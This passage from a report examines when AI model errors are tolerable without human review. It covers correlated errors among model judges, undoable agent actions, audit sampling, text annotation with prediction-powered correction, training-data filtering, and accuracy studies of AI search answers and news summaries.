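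Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they shared a developer or an architecture. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often, even with those factors held constant, so better models may not solve the problem. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published link between them. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But the shop has the same problem whether its two models share a flaw or the ticket is misleading.

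Suppose the second model gets half of the 1,000 tickets wrong, because the same tickets are hard for both models, and repeats the first model's mistake on 60% of those. Then 300 errors go out instead of 20 or fewer. The 60% comes from the leaderboard, but the half is made up for illustration. Kim and colleagues found the same weakness when they used one model's answers to mark the others. Each judging model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct.

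Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. With independent errors, a majority vote of the models should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, and the best single model managed 71.8%. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of *k* judges, the panel is worth about

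$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People also disagreed about many of these sentences, so a panel would probably do better on clear-cut tickets.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes by the same formula. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different developers. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes shared errors to overlapping training text, similar architectures and reused prompts. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the judges' shared mistakes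 on a small set of cases with known answers before choosing how to combine their votes.

Votes by copies of one model can still remove errors that vary from run to run. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, gave GPT-4o-mini, by now an old model, a maths problem and insisted on a wrong answer. Its final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. When six copies voted on each final answer, with four approvals needed and a fresh attempt after every rejection, failures fell to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost.

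Watts and Sokol's simplest formula predicts that enough copies would reduce failures to one in a trillion for about 50 times the cost. They consider this too optimistic because some bad answers win approval more easily than others, and their more careful estimate is 109 times the cost. Both figures extrapolate far beyond a test of 1,000 accepted answers and assume that the answer most likely to win approval is a good one. If the shop's model consistently misreads a clause in the returns policy, its copies will probably misread it too, however many vote.

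### Undoing actions and limiting damage

Some errors will pass every check, but the shop can still limit the harm they do. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a system that lets an agent act first and has people judge the result afterwards. They argued that people often find a result easier to judge than the code that will produce it. The system therefore tries to make actions reversible and to limit the damage from those that can't be undone.

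GoEx offers two ways to undo a database change. It can hold the change open until the user makes it permanent or rolls it back. This is reliable, but it slows the system down and can keep other users waiting. Alternatively, the model can write a reverse action along with the original one, such as deleting a record it has just added. GoEx tests both actions on a small mock database before the user decides whether to keep the change. For files, it can save earlier versions.

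In the second method, the model writes the reverse action and also helps to build the test, so if it misunderstands the original action, it may get the action, the reversal and the test all wrong. Developers who need a guarantee can supply their own list of actions and reversals and restrict the model to those. Patil and colleagues describe a design but report no trial of it, so their paper doesn't show how often undo would work in practice.

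Some actions can't be undone. GoEx could restore a deleted email by keeping a copy, but it can't recall one that somebody has already read. If the shop wrongly tells a customer that her heater is safe and corrects the mistake an hour later, she has already used the heater for that hour. Nor can a correction undo the leak of an address or recover a refund that the customer has already spent. Holding such messages for a few minutes, as the hotel could, helps only if someone or something notices the error in time.

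When the shop cannot undo an action, it has to limit what the agent can do. Patil and colleagues suggest, for example, letting an agent read email but not send it. They note that a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but still not give the agent access to a bank account. GoEx releases passwords only for services that the user's request mentions, which it finds with a simple text search. *Agentao* (2026), a more recent design, aims to grant permissions according to the task, the type of operation and its possible side effects. It is meant to refuse an action when the agent's authority is unclear, and to keep records that let the user reconstruct what happened.

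Limits on the size and number of transactions also help when a model repeats the same mistake all day. If the shop's agent can issue at most 100 refunds a day, of up to $50 each, wrong refunds can't cost the shop more than $5,000 a day, whatever the model's error rate. The cap doesn't help customers whom the agent wrongly refuses.

### Checking a sample afterwards

To find out how many errors still get through, the shop can check a random sample of the replies that went out. Suppose it checks *n* replies and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of such a clean sample is

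$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}$$

which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 clean checks, that means below 1%.

Small samples reveal very little about error rates. When Sánchez reviewed 25 answers that the automatic grader had passed, all of them were right, but according to the paper, up to roughly 13% of such answers could still be wrong (the rule of three gives 12%). To rule out a disaster that happens once in 10,000 replies, the shop would need to check 30,000 replies without finding one, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. Limiting what the model can do is usually a more practical protection against rare disasters.

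The rule assumes that the auditor notices every error. If she catches only 70%, then 300 clean checks show a rate below about 1.4%. The sample also has to be random. The shop can't estimate its error rate from complaints, because customers don't complain about errors they haven't noticed.

A deployer that uses one model for several tasks can pool evidence of its errors. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, imagine a hospital that uses a model for hospital-stay summaries, visit notes and discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves something out in each use, but too rarely for staff to notice a pattern in any one of them. By comparing omissions across all three, staff can see that the model omits information when its input is too long, and the hospital can shorten the input for every use. To save staff time, Kellogg, Ye and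 colleagues suggest having judge models screen the outputs and people review whatever the judges flag. Since a judge may share the first model's mistakes, the hospital should also have people check some outputs that no judge flagged.

A clean sample also goes out of date when the model or the tickets change, which is known as drift. Kellogg and colleagues warn that a vendor may change a model without its customers knowing. Either change can make both the answers and the confidence scores less reliable. The shop can rerun 300 old tickets every morning to detect a change in the model, but only fresh samples will reveal a change in what customers ask.

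Fresh samples may take weeks to reveal a rise in the error rate. Suppose the shop checks 50 replies a week and investigates whenever it finds three or more errors. If the error rate rises from 2% to 6%, each weekly check has about a 58% chance of triggering an investigation. At the old rate, the checks would have triggered a needless investigation about every 13 weeks. A larger sample would detect the change sooner but require more of the checking that the shop wanted to avoid.

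### Errors over many steps

An error rate that is tolerable for single replies can be far too high for an agent that does a job in many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody repairs any errors, the chance of completing 100 steps correctly is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, a 100-step job has about a 90% chance of finishing without an error. A shop whose model is right only 99% of the time per step can get the same result without a better model if an automatic check finds and repairs nine out of ten faulty steps.

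In Sánchez's results, accuracy fell as questions required more linked look-ups. When the folder contained only the relevant documents, all six models correctly answered every question that needed two look-ups. On questions that needed five, accuracy ranged from 55% to 86%, and from 38% to 71% when the folder also contained irrelevant documents. Only seven questions needed five look-ups, and they may have been harder in other ways, so these figures are only a rough measure of how errors compound.

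Steps in real work depend on one another. An agent that sees a test fail can fix its code and try again, but one that opens the wrong customer's record may do everything else correctly and still change the wrong address. Patil and colleagues suggest letting users treat a series of steps as a single unit, so that if any step fails, the system returns to where it started. If a shop's agent changes an address, issues a new label and refunds the postage, either all three changes take effect or none do. This works only if something detects the failure and every step can be undone, which rules out steps such as emailing the customer.

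## Labelling and filtering large collections of text

A model that mislabels one of a million posts leaves the other labels unchanged, whereas an agent that opens the wrong customer's record can spoil every step that follows. No single label matters much if a researcher only wants to know what share of the posts are hostile, or a developer only wants to remove the worst pages from training text, and people could never read all the text anyway. Labelling therefore has the strongest case of any use for going without review, but that case depends on the combined effect of the errors.

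### Models in place of research assistants

Social scientists often turn texts into numbers by "coding" them. They write a codebook, which might define what counts as a tweet about content moderation, and people use it to label thousands of tweets. Trained research assistants are expensive, so many researchers have hired crowd workers, who do small tasks online through platforms such as Amazon's MTurk.

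*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared MTurk workers with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Both used the same codebooks to label 6,183 tweets and news articles, and the study treated research assistants' labels as the right answers. GPT-3.5 was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average. Each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the MTurk price.

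Accuracy varied widely, even on the simple question of whether a text was relevant. GPT-3.5 correctly classified 83% of tweets by members of Congress but only 59% of a set from January 2023, where it misclassified tweets about the suspension of particular users. These figures leave out texts on which two research assistants disagreed, which were presumably harder. When GPT-3.5 labelled a text twice at its default setting, the labels matched 91% of the time, while the two research assistants agreed 79% of the time. This consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

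In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a way to decide whether a model can replace human annotators. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. For each person in turn, the researcher counts how often the model matches the others at least as well as that person does, and how often that person matches them at least as well as the model does. The model beats a person if its share of items is significantly higher than the person's after an allowance for the model's lower cost, and it passes if it beats at least half of the people. The allowance is 20 percentage points when the people are experts, so a model can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

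Calderon and colleagues tried six models, all now outdated, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed when given a suitable prompt. For photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A newer version of the test, *AltRA-Test* (2026), doesn't require the same people to label every item. In its experiments on real data, models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

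Models can also be unreliable at classifying open-ended survey answers. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested three models on German answers about why people take part in surveys, and concluded that a model's coding could differ greatly from human coding. It singled out empty or nonsensical answers, which are common because many respondents lack the time or motivation to answer properly. If a model labels "no idea" as a motive such as curiosity, the results overstate how common that motive is.

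### When errors cancel

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) divides labelling errors into random ones, which vary unpredictably from text to text, and systematic ones, which shift the labels in a consistent direction. Suppose a model rates 10,000 posts for hostility on a scale from 1 to 5. If its ratings are typically one point too high or too low at random, the average will be off by about 0.01. But if the model mistakes swearing for hostility and rates posts 0.2 too high on average, the average will still be 0.2 too high with ten million posts.

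Yes-or-no labels are trickier, because even random mistakes can shift the total, as they did by one point in the hotel chain's reviews. The shift grows when one kind of post is much rarer than the other. If 2,000 of the 10,000 posts are hostile and the model mislabels a random tenth of them all, it misses 200 hostile posts but wrongly flags 800 harmless ones, so the measured share of hostile posts is 26% instead of 20%.

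Even errors that cancel in the total can distort a comparison between groups, as *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows with a short derivation. Suppose men and women wrote equal numbers of posts, and the model overestimates the share of hostile posts by 3 percentage points for men and underestimates it by 3 points for women. The overall share is right, but the gap between men and women is off by 6 points. To avoid this distortion, errors must average zero for every combination of the characteristics that the researcher is comparing (*Benchmark Illusion*, 2026).

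*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that a model whose labels are 95% accurate can still bias a study badly. If men wrote half the posts and all of the model's errors were false flags on those posts, it would wrongly flag 10% of them, creating a 10-point gender gap where none existed.

The size of the error also depends on the prompt. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the model Mistral was used to estimate what share of a set of texts opposed abortion. The estimate was 37.1% with a prompt that emphasised safety and 53.9% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The true share was 67.5%, so the average of the two estimates would still be 22 percentage points too low.

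### Correcting the total with a few hundred hand labels

The last section described audit samples as a way to estimate an error rate. When only a total matters, a random sample can also correct the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave a general method that works for averages, medians and regressions. For a share or an average, the corrected estimate is

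$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i)-Y_i\bigr)$$

The first term is the model's average label over the *N* texts that nobody has read. The second is the average difference between the model's label, *f*(*X*), and the human label, *Y*, on *n* texts that have both.

Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 posts as hostile. People then label another 500 posts drawn at random from the same source. The model labels 32% of these as hostile and the people label 26% as hostile, so the model's figure is 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 points from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 24% for the whole collection.

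The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f}}{N}}$$

where the first variance measures how much the model's errors vary and the second how much its labels vary. If the model wrongly flags 8% of the 500 posts and misses 2%, the variance of the errors is 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The variance of the labels is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With *n* = 500 and *N* = 10,000, the interval is about ±2.9 points. The 500 hand labels alone would give 26% ± 3.8 points. To get ±2.9 from hand labels alone, the researcher would need about 900 of them, so the machine labels save people from reading about 400 posts.

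More machine labels hardly help after that. Even an unlimited number would only shrink the interval to ±2.7 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 posts that people read. Without the correction, the researcher would report 30% ± 0.9 points from the 10,000 machine labels and 30% ± 0.09 points from a million, and both estimates would be about 6 points too high.

The method makes no assumptions about how good the model is. Bad labels leave the interval valid but can make it wider than the one from hand labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by weighting the model's labels according to their accuracy.

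The method assumes that people label the sample correctly and that the sample represents the whole collection. The researcher also can't use the same 500 posts to develop the model. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing data this way makes the errors look smaller than they are and the intervals too narrow. Rewriting the prompt until it does well on the 500 posts would probably have the same effect.

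A researcher might have people read only the posts that the model labels with low confidence, but the simple formula would then fail because those posts are not a random sample. The model's confidence can also be nearly useless for predicting which labels are right. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports a task about empathy in which labels with at least 90% confidence were right 38.3% of the time, against a base rate of 37.1%.

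### How the choice of model or prompt can produce a finding

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often uncorrected labels lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts each, collecting 13 million labels. They used these to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they checked whether the model's labels gave the same answer as human labels. The answer could be a significant difference between the two groups, in either direction, or no significant difference.

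GPT-4o was one of the best models Baumann and colleagues tested. Its labels showed a significant difference in 26% of cases where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Baumann and colleagues average the error rates for the two kinds of case, which gives a risk of 31%. For the smallest models, the risk was about 50%, hardly better than the 53% they got by assigning labels at random.

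This doesn't mean that 31% of published findings based on model labels are wrong. About half of the hypotheses came from splitting texts by keyword rather than from the original data on their authors or sources. The comparison also counts two nearly identical results as opposite conclusions if they fall on either side of the usual threshold for significance. Mistakes were most common near the threshold but still frequent far from it.

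Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" to mean any wrong conclusion that results from how a researcher sets up the model, whether by accident or on purpose. A researcher can do it on purpose by labelling the same texts with many combinations of model and prompt, running the analysis on each set of labels, and publishing the one that gives the desired result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, at least one of the combinations they tried produced a false one. Where a real difference existed, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, a researcher could still produce a false difference in 69.7% of cases where none existed. A reader who sees only the published combination has almost no way to tell that the researcher tried others.

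Careful prompting does little to protect an honest researcher from wrong conclusions. In a statistical analysis of what predicted them, prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the analysis could explain. This is compatible with the results on deliberate manipulation, because a dishonest researcher needs only one prompt that happens to give the desired answer, even if prompt style makes little difference on average.

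Hand labels protected much better against false positives, which fell to around 10% with just 100 labels and no model. Two correction methods similar in purpose to prediction-powered inference also reduced false positives, but they increased the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. To see why, suppose that in the invented example men wrote half of both the 10,000 posts and the 500 hand-labelled ones, and women wrote the rest. Without a correction, the margin on the gap between them is about ±1.8 points, so a gap of 4 points looks significant even if the model's errors created it. With the correction, the margin is about ±5.7 points, so the researcher will usually miss a real gap of 4 points.

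More surprisingly, 1,000 hand labels alone gave an overall risk of about 20%, lower than any method that also used a model. In theory, accurate machine labels should have helped. One possible reason they didn't is that Baumann and colleagues used at most about 10,000 texts per task, and often far fewer, while machine labels help most when the collection is much larger than the hand-labelled sample.

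Newer models appear to label texts better than older ones. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The recent models agreed with three human coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another. The models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that also divided people. Clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement among the human coders and between people and models. Nakamura and colleagues argue that many apparent model errors come from ambiguities in the text or the rules, so a human label should not automatically count as the right answer.

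This is the best reply to the critics, but it doesn't settle whether the resulting studies are sound. The three coders were the paper's authors, and agreement rates don't measure which way the disagreements lean. People may split evenly over whether sarcastic posts are hostile, while a model calls every one hostile. The model would then agree with each person about as often as people agree with each other, yet its estimate of the share of hostile posts could be several percentage points higher than theirs. Baumann and colleagues had also removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of the errors they found. Even models that passed Calderon and colleagues' test could lead to wrong conclusions.

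Researchers can make deliberate hacking harder by registering the model and prompt before seeing any results, and by reporting every combination they tried. Baumann and colleagues found that 85 of 93 papers on using models for labelling recommended it, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those 85 did not validate the models. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that researchers still report their choices inconsistently. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends comparing a varied set of models, because one or two are not enough. This would expose results that depend on one model, but models tend to share errors, so their agreement can't replace a hand-labelled sample.

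### Filtering text to train other models

Developers label text on a much larger scale when they choose training data for language models. FineWeb is a public collection of web pages containing 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. For *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), FineWeb's creators had Llama-3-70B, then a leading open model, score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier to imitate those scores and ran it over the whole collection. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, keeps only pages that scored at least 3 and contains 1.3 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling even this smaller set directly with a cheap model would cost about $46 million.

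A filter's errors are usually tolerable because developers have plenty of text and can test the result. The errors don't cancel as they can in a total, since wrongly keeping one page doesn't restore another that was wrongly removed. But developers can train one model on the filtered text and another on different text, then compare the two. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu needed almost ten times fewer tokens to match the final score of a model trained on another open dataset. *TBDFiltering* (2026) used a different filter, which beat random selection on eight tests. A few bad pages probably do little harm. *From Data to Device* (2026) adapted the recipe to German, and the model trained on rejected text did worst but still learned something.

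Such tests can miss a systematic error. FineWeb-Edu's filter favours history and science and removes pages about entertainment, business and travel. MMLU mostly resembles school and university exams, so a model could score well even if it had learned less about planning a holiday.

Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, tried to fix this by replacing the single score with labels for 18 properties, including depth of reasoning, commercial bias and personal information, which developers can combine as they choose. In one run, their model labelled about 500 million documents in 3.5 hours on 3,936 graphics processors, and they have released labels for more than three billion. But they measured its accuracy against Gemini 3 Pro's labels for 3,000 documents, not human labels. If Gemini systematically misjudges legal writing, a model that copies the mistake will score better than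 one that avoids it.

Developers also need to know which kind of error does more harm. *LittleLearner* describes a filter for a model that should learn only what American children learn up to fifth grade. The filter discards more than half of the suitable text so that almost nothing more advanced gets through. A filter for private information is harder to leave unreviewed, because a model could memorise somebody's home address from one missed page.

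### When only the total counts

A researcher can reasonably leave most labels unchecked if the labels are used to calculate a total or a comparison, people have labelled a random sample large enough to correct that result for the model's errors, and the researcher chose the model and prompt before seeing the result. For a comparison, the sample needs enough texts from each group. For training data, the equivalent check is to train a model on the filtered text and test what it does worse as well as what it does better. This check is enough only if no single missed page could do serious harm.

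These safeguards don't protect individuals if someone later uses the labels to make decisions about them. In the invented example, the model flagged 160 of the 500 hand-labelled posts, and 40 of those flags were wrong. At that rate, about 750 of the 3,000 flagged posts in the main collection are not hostile. If a platform uses the same labels to remove posts, it will wrongly penalise their authors by taking those posts down.

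## Summaries, translations and search answers shown to the public

Errors in individual labels can cancel out in a total, but that can't justify publishing summaries or translations without review, because people read these one at a time. A shopper who sees a winter coat listed as a raincoat, for example, isn't helped by correct titles on other coats.

The case for publishing this text without human review rests mainly on volume. If a marketplace has ten million listings and a translator needs 20 seconds to check each title, checking one language would take about 55,600 hours, or roughly a year's work for 30 people, and many of the items would have sold by then. Search answers leave even less time for review, because the system writes them while the user waits. Publishers can also argue that each item is minor and that readers would often have nothing otherwise. The same reasoning applies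 to automatic captions, although these make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others.

### Translated listings on eBay

Some of the best evidence of benefit predates ChatGPT. In 2014 eBay introduced its own translation system for Spanish-speaking buyers in Latin America. It translated their searches into English and the titles of the resulting items into Spanish. The system matched phrases statistically and was not a large language model. Language experts corrected some of its output, but translations appeared within milliseconds, so nobody could check each one before the buyer saw it.

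Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, compared American exports on eBay to these countries with American exports to countries that did not get the system. They fitted the equation

$$\log Y_{ct} = \beta\, T_c \times \mathrm{Post}_t + \gamma\, XR_{ct} + \eta_c + \xi_t + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

where *Y* is exports to country *c* in month *t*, *T* is 1 for countries that got the system and 0 for the rest, Post is 1 after the launch, and *XR* is the exchange rate. The term η absorbs lasting differences between countries, and ξ absorbs whatever affects every country in a given month, such as Christmas shopping. The effect of the new system is β.

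The working paper put the rise in exports at 17.5% to 20.9%, depending on the period compared. In the version published in 2019, Brynjolfsson and colleagues give 10.9%. The effect was larger for cheap products, long titles and inexperienced buyers, which fits with better translation making items easier to find and understand.

The eBay buyers in the study already had machine translation from Microsoft's Bing, so the study compares two translation systems. According to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, experts accepted 82% of Spanish listing titles under Bing and 90% under the new system. Reducing the share of bad titles from 18% to 10% raised trade by about a tenth, so the errors eBay had tolerated had been reducing its sellers' sales.

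The study also counts a sale as a gain even if a mistranslated title led the buyer to order the wrong thing. Brynjolfsson warned against generalising from the study because eBay could replace its translation system without changing much else about its business.

### Google's AI Overviews

For many searches, Google now shows an AI Overview, an answer written by its Gemini models, above the ordinary results. Oumi, an AI start-up, tested these answers for the New York Times, which published the results in April 2026. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, using factual questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA set. It used one model to check whether each overview answered the question correctly and another, its own HallOumi++, to check whether the cited passages supported each sentence.

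The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives the main results, from which the last row of this table follows:

| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct overviews that their sources did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Overviews both correct and fully supported | about 54% | about 40% |

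Google's system became more accurate, but its answers became harder to verify. It sometimes made errors even when it had found the right page. When asked about the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it found the website that lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member but answered that there was no record of his induction. It also said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986, using a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that disagreed with one another.

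The 56% includes every overview in which Oumi found even one unsupported claim, even if that claim had nothing to do with the question. Oumi compared the overviews only with the passages that Google had linked to, and it doesn't know what other text Gemini received. The missing support may sometimes have been further down the same page, where a reader who opened the link would find it only by reading beyond the linked passage.

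Google replied that the study had "serious holes". It objected that one AI had graded another, that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, and that people don't search for the things it asks about. Oumi checked the AI's grading by hand, but only on a small sample that included 25 accurate overviews. Google prefers a corrected version of SimpleQA with about a quarter of the questions. Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by at most about three percentage points, so wrong answers in SimpleQA might explain part of the 9% error rate but probably not most of it.

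The objection about unrealistic questions is stronger. Ortiz explains in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that OpenAI included in SimpleQA only questions that had made at least one of its older models hallucinate. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this objection was "somewhat valid". However, SimpleQA also leaves out every question whose answer changes over time, such as who holds an office or when a deadline falls, and those may be harder for a search engine to answer than a date in a museum's history. Google could settle much of the dispute by publishing independently verified figures, which it had not done when Ortiz wrote. It has launched newer Gemini models since February, so the results of either round may not describe today's overviews.

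The headline number was more fragile than the test. The New York Times wrote, in a passage reprinted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The calculation behind it is presumably

$$\frac{5\ \text{trillion searches a year} \times 0.09}{8{,}760\ \text{hours}} \approx 51\ \text{million an hour}$$

This is correct only if every search shows an overview and real searches go wrong as often as SimpleQA questions. Not every search shows one. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) assumes that half do, which gives 616 million wrong answers a day, or about 26 million an hour. If the error rate on real searches were 2%, the hourly figure would fall to about 6 million. Both the share of searches with overviews and the 2% error rate are guesses.

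Even 6 million errors is a lot, but the total doesn't show whether they are tolerable. It rises with use, as the number of right answers does, and a wrong museum date adds as much to it as a wrong dose of medicine.

### Summaries of the news

Apple's notification summaries caused more trouble with far fewer known errors, because they appeared under other publishers' names. The feature condensed several alerts on an iPhone into a line or two. In December 2024 it made BBC News appear to report that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. He had not, and the BBC complained. A summary of New York Times alerts wrongly stated that Benjamin Netanyahu had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant. In January 2025 another summary stated that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, when he had not yet played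 the final.

An editor could have corrected any of these in seconds, but each phone generated its own summary of the alerts its owner had received, so there was no common text for an editor to read. The BBC could not see the summaries in advance, so it had no way to protect its reputation. Apple switched the feature off for news apps that January and brought it back later in 2025 with a warning that a summary may change the meaning of a headline.

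For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters) and the BBC had journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries rate 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants gave these answers in May and June 2025, and the journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

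The overall figure includes more than factual errors. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, including some that gave no source at all. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers. Gemini raised the overall figure considerably, because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. The journalists also worked for organisations with an interest in the outcome, and their questions asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would do.

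Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused just 0.5% of questions, so they rarely declined the difficult ones. In the BBC journalists' ratings, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37% in this one.

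In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 study, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), but other organisations had begun testing newer models, with widely differing results. In May 2026 Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, found factual errors in nearly 36% of answers about elections, though The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* notes that the company used its own AI model to grade them. Just before the American midterm elections that November, Forum AI reported nearly 40%, but Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) points out that the news agency's account gave neither the number of questions nor the scoring method.

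In October 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven services, including AI Overviews, and found a clear factual error in only 5.1% of answers (NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Error rates varied more between services than between questions, and Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive when the test used automated access. The non-profit replied that it had compared those results with results from Claude's ordinary website and found them similar.

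The gap between 5% and 40% probably has more to do with what each test asked and counted as an error than with changes in the models over a few weeks. An average error rate also gives a publisher little information about its worst cases. In Forum AI's test, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real one. A voter who relied on that answer could not have undone the mistake. For questions like this, a search engine could show the official election page instead of a generated answer and lose very little.

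Some errors are also too plausible for most readers to catch. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. One question was how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, Gemini took the total up to and including 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's arrivals, 2,316. The subtraction was right, but the answer, 12,210, still included the people who had arrived on 1 August.

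### Harm too small to see in one answer

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue that the main danger comes from small errors, such as a slightly wrong migration figure, even though each one harms hardly anyone. They use the term "careless speech" for output that is plausible, helpful and confident but contains inaccuracies, misleading references or bias. They worry less about obvious hallucinations than about slight mistakes and oversimplifications, which can convince even experts. Over time, they argue, these errors make public knowledge worse and more uniform, which damages science, education and the shared facts on which democratic debate depends. They want the law to oblige developers to reduce careless speech.

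If the harm adds up across readers, a publisher can include it in the ordinary cost calculation. A mistake that does a hundredth of a cent of harm to each of a million readers does $100 of harm. But no single reader has a reason to report the mistake, and the publisher has little reason to look for it.

The argument is stronger if the harm grows faster than the number of errors. When one travel guide gets the Marley museum's date wrong, a reader can find the right date in another guide. If most readers and travel writers use the same search engine, its wrong date spreads to the other guides, where a reader might have noticed the error. The harm from an error then depends on how many other people rely on the same system, which tests of single answers can't measure.

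Neither version is easy to test. Wachter and colleagues accept that the harms are hard to quantify, and they argue from how the models work and why truth matters to a society. Some newer evidence is also more encouraging than their account. Full Fact found that the chatbots usually answered correctly and resisted well-established falsehoods, so chatbots may improve the beliefs of people who would otherwise have relied on rumours. But uniformity could still be a problem even if chatbots are accurate on average, because people who consult different imperfect sources at least make different mistakes.

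Some philosophers object to the models' indifference to truth, whatever their error rate. They build on Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which Narayanan and Kapoor also used, and distinguish a hard kind, meant to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from a soft kind that requires only a lack of concern for truth. They argue that language models produce at least the soft kind, because they are designed to produce convincing text and any truth in it is incidental. In their view, connecting a model to a database wouldn't fix this, because the model would use what it retrieved only to make its text more convincing.

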